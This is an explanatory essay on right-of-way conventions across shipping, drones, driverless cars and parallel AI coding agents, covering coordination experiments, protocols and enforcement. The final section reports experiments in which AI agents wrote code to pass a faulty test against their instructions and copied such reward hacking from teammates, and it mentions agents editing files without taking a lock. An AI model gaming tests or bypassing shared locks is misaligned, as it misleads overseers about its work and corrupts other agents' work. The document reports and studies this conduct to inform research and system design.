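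In controlled experiments reported in *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed two features together only 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent doing both. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with Claude Opus 4.8, in which two programmers each give an agent a task without consulting each other. In 50 pairs of tasks, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, and in another 35, the two pieces of code have to fit together. Both tasks can always be completed, and the agents succeed only if the combined program does both.

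| Arrangement | Incompatible edits | Code that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| The second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both work at once and know about each other | 26% | 60% |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, and each also sees the other's task | 56% | 83% |

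Making one agent go first recovered most of the lost performance and used about the same number of tokens. The pattern was much the same across six combinations of open models and agent software. But a queue gets slow with hundreds of agents. Mediratta and colleagues also chose tasks that were certain to interact, so the figures don't show how often agents clash in ordinary work.

Messages helped little because the agents read them too late. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. Sometimes each agent left it to the other to combine the two changes, or both avoided the disputed code, which is mutual yield. When each could see the other's task, they usually agreed which one would own the disputed code. Pairs that agreed succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for pairs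 that didn't, although the pairs that agreed may have had easier tasks.

An agent that goes second can also overwrite the first agent's work. This happened in 23% of hand-offs when the agents' tasks were incompatible. Showing agents the edit history doubled the overall rate of overwriting, from 15% to 30%. In their transcripts, the agents often seemed to mistake the other agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task. The second agent therefore needs to know which existing work it must not change.

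### Dividing the work beforehand

Many developers avoid the need for a priority rule by giving agents separate work, much as traffic lanes keep ships apart. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of the 14 developers studied did this. Lin's team eventually had planning agents divide a project into tasks and worker agents complete them on separate copies of the project, which let hundreds of workers run at once. The workers still clashed occasionally, but Lin found it more efficient to let them repair the damage than to prevent every clash.

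Scheduling can also prevent clashes that warnings come too late to stop. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches in nine scripted scenarios. One succeeded without coordination, four with a system that warned agents about conflicts, and all nine with a planner that kept conflicting work apart. When up to 32 agents rewrote the same file at once, the warnings prevented no clashes. The scenarios were simple, but Mediratta and colleagues found the same timing problem with messages.

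Separation works only if the work can be divided. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents at Anthropic that claimed tasks by creating lock files. If two claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate bugs to fix. When the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files, so that each agent worked on different bugs.

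Agents can also interfere without editing the same thing. Lyu and colleagues describe one agent that had to repair every service running a faulty version of some software, and another that had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the first had repaired it, and created its copy after the first had listed what needed fixing. Both reported success, but the new copy was faulty. This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started.

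### Endless repairs and payments

Agents that notify each other of every change can end up in livelock, where each agent does its job correctly but their updates keep triggering each other forever. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, agent A must set x to half of y, and agent B must set y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8, A changes x to 4 and B changes y to 2. A is notified that y has changed and sets x to 1, B responds by setting y to 0.5, and so on.

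CoAgent prevents this by giving each agent a fixed rank at the start and telling it only about changes made by agents ranked before it. If A ranks first, A sets x to 4, B sets y to 2, and both stop, as if A had finished before B began. The agents still work at the same time, and a later one repairs only the steps that an earlier agent's change has invalidated. On the ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and almost as accurate.

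This depends on an agent being able to undo a step it took too early, which is a problem for purchasing agents. An agent can restore an old version of a file, but it can't reliably take back a payment or an email. CoAgent therefore blocks such actions until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. That is safe, but a purchasing agent could miss out on a ticket or a good price while it waits, especially if buyers outside the system don't have to.

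### What agent protocols specify

Widely used agent protocols seem to leave developers to set priority between agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. Sarkar points out that it doesn't provide mutual exclusion, which would keep a second agent from using a resource while the first is using it. If two agents make conflicting bookings in the same calendar through MCP, the calendar's own software has to determine which one counts.

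Lyu and colleagues list what CoAgent needs from the software it runs on, including a way to add tools and a channel between agents. They describe these as standard in MCP and in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. But CoAgent has to rank the agents itself, and it can rank only those whose actions pass through it.

Letting agents message each other does not replace a right-of-way rule, because messages can arrive late or go unread, as they did in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment. A protocol could define a standard way to claim a resource, when a claim expires, and how to tell which of two claims came first. The service that holds the resource would need to record the time of each claim, because an agent that reported its own arrival time or rank could lie to gain priority.

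## Who sets the conventions and what makes agents keep them

Even when a protocol records which agent claimed a file first, somebody must choose the right-of-way rule, and the agents need a reason to obey it. Governments can agree on a rule and impose it, a designer can build one into every agent beforehand, or agents can settle into one by meeting repeatedly. Most conventions that work arose in more than one of these ways.

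### How the 1863 rules spread

Britain and France could not give orders to other countries' ships on the open sea. They put the rules of 1863 into force in their own waters and sent copies to other maritime countries, urging consistent rules "without distinction of flag or of place", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A member of the US House introduced a similar bill early in 1864. President Lincoln signed it on 29 April, and it took effect on 1 September. By the end of that year, more than thirty countries had adopted the rules.

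Lewis's account of convention helps explain why other countries adopted the new rules so quickly. Once British and French ships followed them, a country that kept different rules endangered its own ships whenever they met a British or French one.

American judges later treated this agreement as law. In 1867 the American sailing ship *Berkshire* was crossing the Atlantic at night with a white light instead of the coloured sidelights that the rules required. The officers of a British steamer, the *Scotia*, mistook the ship for a distant steamer, steered accordingly and hit it. The *Berkshire*'s owners recovered nothing. In *The Scotia*, the US Supreme Court held that the rules had become the law of the sea because more than thirty of the main trading nations had accepted them, not because of any one country's authority.

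Today a government that wants to change the COLREGs takes its proposal to IMO. Two-thirds of the governments voting must approve it, first in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee and then in the IMO Assembly. The change takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the countries bound by the rules object, so a government that does nothing counts as agreeing. This helps keep a revision from stalling, as one did after a 1929 conference agreed on new rules that the US Senate never approved and the maritime nations never ratified.

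### What the code for autonomous ships requires

In May 2026, IMO adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships on international voyages. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage.

The code leaves the right-of-way rules as they are. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), an autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs, and its navigation system should have a means of taking action in accordance with them. The chapter on navigation gives autonomous ships no special priority, and no extra duty to keep clear. It adds some expectations of its own:

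- Decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits.
- The system should base any avoiding action on an assessment of the risk.
- Avoiding one ship should not create an intolerable risk to another.
- A person should be able to override the system immediately, by simple means that are independent of it.

The third of these goes a little further than rules written for two ships, because it requires the designer to consider the *Tricolor* as well as the *Clary*. But the chapter doesn't numerically define "timely" or any of the terms that determine which ship must give way.

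The navigation chapter deliberately sets goals and leaves makers free to choose how to meet them. Panos Stavrakakis of the Cyprus Marine and Maritime Institute, quoted in IMarEST's *MASS Code*, argues that prescriptive rules can become a huge barrier to efficiency and safety. That is a good argument about sensors, since two makers can use different equipment and both do well, but a poor one about the line between a head-on meeting and a crossing. Two makers who draw that line differently can each meet the goal in tests and still build ships that misread each other.

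The override could also cause trouble. Suppose an autonomous ship is standing on when an operator ashore takes over and slows it down. The other ship's officer, who was counting on it to keep its speed, sees only an unexplained change. The same could happen if the ship loses its connection and enters its *fallback state*, a predefined condition for when it can no longer operate within its limits. Stopping may be a safe fallback in an empty sea, but it breaks the stand-on duty.

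The code has been in use since 1 July 2026, but only on a voluntary basis. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group that drafted it conceded that 2032 was ambitious.

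Before then, governments are supposed to try out the voluntary code and report what they learn. The working group ran out of time to plan this trial, so the committee put it on the agenda for December 2026. The trial would be a good time to collect different makers' thresholds and run their programs against each other.

### Conventions that grow from repeated meetings

Fishing boats in the Firth of Clyde keep out of the way of tankers by a custom that no government chose. The economist Peyton Young modelled how such customs can arise in a 1993 paper, *The Evolution of Conventions*. In his model, people from a large population meet at random. Each looks at a sample of recent meetings and picks the action that would do best against it. Occasionally someone makes a mistake or tries something else.

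Suppose everyone means to drive on the right, but drivers go left by mistake 5% of the time, and each driver chooses a side based on ten recent meetings. A driver will switch to the left only if the other driver went left in more than half of those meetings, which happens in about one in 360,000 samples. If drivers looked at only four meetings, it would happen in about one in 2,100. Mistakes can therefore dislodge any convention eventually, and short memories make this much more likely. Young showed that when mistakes are rare, a population with two possible conventions spends nearly all its time in the one that is harder to dislodge.

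Driving on the left and driving on the right work equally well, so neither convention is harder to replace than the other. Right of way is different because one side can gain from breaking the rule. In the earlier game between identical agents, each loses 20 in a crash. An agent with priority does best by going as long as fewer than one in 11 of the agents without priority push in. Above that, it does better to yield, even though it has priority. Agents without priority have no reason to push in unless they expect more than ten in 11 of the agents with priority to yield.

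A priority rule can therefore collapse because the agents it favours stop going first. Once somewhat more than 9% of agents go first when they should yield, those with priority learn to hang back. For a while, both agents yield in many meetings, because most agents without priority still obey the rule. Then the agents without priority notice that nobody is using it and start to go first, which reverses the convention.

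As crashes get worse, it takes a smaller share of agents failing to give way to make dodging worthwhile. If the loss from a crash is 200 instead of 20, that share is about one in 100. This fits the Clyde custom, since a collision that scratches a tanker can sink a trawler. Trawler crews would do well to dodge even if 98 in 100 tankers gave way as they should.

A robotaxi company could use this against its competitors. If its cars made up a tenth of the traffic and always pushed in, it could teach other cars to yield to everybody. In the model, however, agents can't identify the agents they meet. Cars that recognised the company's vehicles would learn to yield only to those.

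Populations of language models can form conventions too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They put models into groups of 24 to 200 agents and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a shared list, such as a letter of the alphabet. Both gained if the names matched and lost if they didn't, and each then saw the other's choice. Each agent had a record of only its own recent meetings and was not told that it belonged to a group.

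Each group nevertheless settled on a single name. The groups also favoured some names over others, even where an agent choosing alone showed no preference. Adding enough agents that always used a different name made the whole group switch to it. The number needed varied a good deal with the model and with how strongly the group favoured the old name.

The naming game result is good evidence that such agents can create a convention of the head-on kind, in which everyone does the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about priority, because nobody in the naming game goes second, so no agent has a motive to defect once the group has settled. Copies of one model also reason alike, which helps them match in this game but made them deadlock in the dining philosophers experiments.

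Two of the researchers later studied group size with Flint and Pastor-Satorras in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). They found that interaction could strengthen a model's own bias, override it or produce a new one, and that the outcome did not change with group size in any simple way. Developers therefore can't assume that a thousand agents will settle into the same polite routine they saw between two.

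### Laws built into the agents

A designer who controls every agent can impose a convention instead of waiting for one to appear. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) defines a *social law* as a set of restrictions on what agents may do in each situation. The law has to forbid enough to prevent collisions while still letting the agents do their jobs. The paper calls a law useful if every agent can always get from any of its important states to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

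In one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's examples, robots move on a square grid, and the law makes each robot keep moving along a single loop through all the squares. The robots never collide or deadlock, and they need no sensors, messages or priority rule, but their journeys can take much longer. On a ten-by-ten grid, a robot that wants to reach the square just behind it has to go all the way round, which takes 99 steps. Without the law, no journey would need more than 18. Shoham and Tennenholtz also describe laws that waste much less time by giving the grid something like main roads and side streets.

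The general problem of finding a useful law is *NP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This matters less for a warehouse, because it needs only one good law for its own floor, and its designer can choose a floor plan that makes that law easy to find.

A larger limit is that a social law has no effect on an agent whose designer never adopted it. Outside a warehouse or a single company's fleet, somebody has to persuade or compel the other designers to adopt it. The collision-avoidance units on airliners work as a designed-in law because regulators require every new system to be compatible with the old ones. Even that did not prevent the collision at Überlingen, where one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of its unit.

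### Drones and the contest for priority

Shipowners have little reason to fight over the starboard rule, since each ship gains from it about as often as it loses. But a rule that ranks one class above another always favors the same class. People in the United States have been arguing over this kind of rule since August 2025, when the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, mostly at low altitude.

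The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, about 600 kilograms. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the proposal, they would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, except in four cases:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, either by ADS-B Out, a standard transmitter, or by an approved alternative.
- It is in the controlled airspace around busier airports, known as Class B and Class C.
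- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over one of the most densely populated areas.

Existing right-of-way rules in the air depend largely on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre, much like Rule 18 at sea. AOPA, the US pilots' association, says the groups that stand to lose most from the change include firefighting, agricultural and medical pilots, balloonists and parachutists.

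The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right of way. Some commenters thought priority would become confusing if it varied by area. Others raised practical problems with making crewed aircraft yield to drones. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* objects that the proposal shifts the burden of avoiding collisions onto aircraft with people aboard.

A pilot can give way only to a drone they know is there. The proposal would bar these drones from using ADS-B Out because the FAA fears that too many transmitters would overload the frequencies, as AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains. A pilot without a transmitter would usually have to spot the drone by eye. The drone would need equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position only in Class B and C airspace and over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere,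 a crop-spraying aircraft and a drone could both fly straight on, neither having detected the other. A joint statement published by AOPA (2025) asks the FAA to require that equipment on drones in all airspace, which would also allow simpler priority rules.

A broken transmitter could also cause the same outcome. The aircraft's pilot would expect the drone to yield, but the drone would assume the aircraft was not broadcasting and claim priority. The FAA seems to have noticed the danger, since it asked whether the alternative devices could warn users of a fault when it reopened comments for two weeks in January 2026.

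The main argument for the proposal is cost. Some commenters thought that the sensors a drone needs to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position were prohibitively expensive and not proven to make flying safer. Transmitters for pilots could be simpler. The FAA plans to define a cheap portable device that pilots could carry "solely to retain right of way", as quoted by AIN. The proposal would in effect reward pilots with priority for broadcasting, which could work well once they can buy the device. In January the FAA was still asking which devices existed and how soon others could reach the market.

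Business aviation's main association instead wants every aircraft to broadcast its position, according to DroneXL's *Business Aviation Group Pushes FAA for Universal Electronic Conspicuity* (2025). The FAA had considered requiring crewed aircraft to carry ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost. General Aviation News (2025) reports that the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents amateur builders and pilots, opposed the change in right of way but welcomed that the proposal would not reserve airspace for drones alone.

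*Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent its final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public. By law, the FAA has until 7 December to issue the rule. The review was still going on as of 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), so pilots don't yet know whether the FAA has kept the right-of-way change.

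### Fault, licences and investigations at sea

Most officers obey the COLREGs because they don't want to collide. The law matters more when an officer could save time by breaking a rule and probably get away with it.

American courts have placed a heavy burden of proof on ships that break collision rules since *The Pennsylvania*, a Supreme Court case of 1873. The steamship *Pennsylvania* had hit a sailing ship in thick fog. The steamer was going too fast, but the sailing ship had been ringing a bell when the rules required a foghorn. The court held that a ship that breaks a rule meant to prevent collisions must prove that the breach could not have been a cause, not just that it probably wasn't. Since that is very hard to prove, owners have good reason to obey the rules even when a breach looks harmless.

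The drawback is that officers may obey to protect themselves rather than to avoid the other ship, as captains did under the port helm rule. A maker of autonomous ships who faced the same presumption might put satisfying a court ahead of programming the ships to make clear what they will do next.

Most other maritime countries chose a different approach in a convention signed at Brussels in 1910. It abolished legal presumptions of fault in collision cases and made each ship liable in proportion to its share of the blame. If the court can't work out the shares, the ships pay equally. The United States never joined, and its courts went on splitting the loss equally between ships at fault until 1975.

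Suppose that a collision costs 10 million dollars and one ship is 90% to blame. Its owner bears 9 million under the Brussels rule, but only 5 million under equal division, the same as if the blame had been even. Proportional fault therefore gives even a crew that has already made a mistake a reason not to make it worse. It also gives the crew of a stand-on ship a reason to act when the other ship plainly isn't going to, because insisting on priority to the end can cost the owner money.

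These rules affect the owner's finances, but others apply to the ship's officers, who need certificates that governments can suspend or withdraw. Investigators such as the MAIB look for causes and don't apportion blame, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. Their reports can change how officers are trained and ships are equipped, whereas a court judgment mostly settles who pays.

Autonomous ships fit into this system fairly well. Under IMO's code, one master is responsible for the ship at any given time, whether aboard or ashore. Each ship should carry a safety certificate, and the remote operations centre should keep its data in tamper-proof storage. A court would know whom to question and would probably have better records than it had for the *Verity*.

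### Tickets for driverless cars

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They let it go because state law allowed them to ticket only a driver, and the car had no driver.

A law that took effect on 1 July 2026 fills the gap. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also grants and withdraws permits for driverless cars.

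A notice about a self-driving car's software may be more effective than a ticket to a human driver, even without a fine, because it could lead the company to correct its whole fleet instead of affecting one driver. This depends on the department looking for patterns across notices. Each notice may look trivial alone, but ten for failing to yield at the same sort of junction point to a fault in the program.

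Notices can enforce only existing rules, such as the one a robotaxi breaks when it takes another driver's turn at a four-way stop. Two robotaxis stuck nose to nose in a narrow street have probably broken no rule about priority, though an officer might cite both for blocking traffic. A notice could make the company do something about standoffs, but it wouldn't establish which car should have backed up.

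### Agents without an identifiable operator

Lercher and colleagues' auditor could usually identify the ship that broke the agreed ranking, but identifying the violator helps only if a court or regulator can find somebody responsible for it. A language-model agent that books tickets or edits a public project may act through an account that nobody can trace.

| Method at sea | What it relies on | What could replace it |
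|---|---|---|
| Damages | An owner with money, or a ship that a court can seize | A deposit held by the platform |
| Certificates | An officer who can't easily become someone else | Access rights tied to a costly identity |
| Presumed fault | Evidence of who broke which rule | The platform's own log |
| Investigation | Records, and people who can change their practice | Logs, with changes to the platform instead of the agent |

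The seizure of ships is the most useful precedent. A court can arrest a ship in port and hold it until somebody puts up security, even if the owner is abroad or hard to identify. A platform can do much the same to an anonymous agent by requiring a deposit before it joins a queue. Suppose jumping the queue is worth 2 dollars to the agent and the platform catches one attempt in four. If the agent forfeits its deposit when caught, a deposit of more than 8 dollars makes jumping lose money on average. The platform also has to be honest, since it keeps the log and holds the money.

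Suspending an agent's access works less well, because its operator can open another account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, shows that when people can shed a bad reputation by changing their names, everyone else has to treat newcomers with suspicion, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A platform could put new accounts at the back of the queue, but honest new agents would then wait as long as banned ones that had returned under new accounts.

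Even at sea, a ship can broadcast a false identity. The successor to the current tracking system will add authentication to make this harder. IMO expects the rules introducing the new system to take effect on 1 January 2028.

The simplest remedy is to make breaking the rule impossible. A service can reject any write from an agent that doesn't hold the lock, without identifying the agent. This works for files, seats and accounts, but not for streets or sea lanes, where agents can enter the disputed space without anyone's permission.

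### When agents see others break a rule

Agents that can break a rule may learn to do so from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on a related problem, cheating in programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task, and not to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

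Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' work, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. These figures come from different experiments, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record showed only honest work | 4% |
| Record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record showed a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

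About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it stayed at 12%. On the second problem no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depended on the task.

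After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

None of the tasks involved right of way, and two differences make it risky to apply the numbers to it. First, a teammate's cheat gave agents a method as well as a precedent, because every honest solution failed and the record contained code that passed. An agent in a queue already knows how to push in, so it learns only that pushing in works when it sees another agent do it. Second, one agent's cheating did not reduce what the next could gain by cheating. Agents that push in get in each other's way, and in the crossing game they stop benefiting from it once more than one in 11 of the agents with priority refuse to yield.

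The experiments make it more plausible that agents could learn from one another to ignore a lock. At Cursor, some agents edited a file without taking the lock, and other agents could read those edits. If the platform accepts such edits, the other agents may learn that the lock is optional, and Young's model suggests that a few examples might be enough. If the platform refuses them, the other agents have no successful example to copy. Researchers could test this directly by having agents queue for a shared file, planting one that jumps the queue, and comparing what the others do when the jump succeeds and when it fails.
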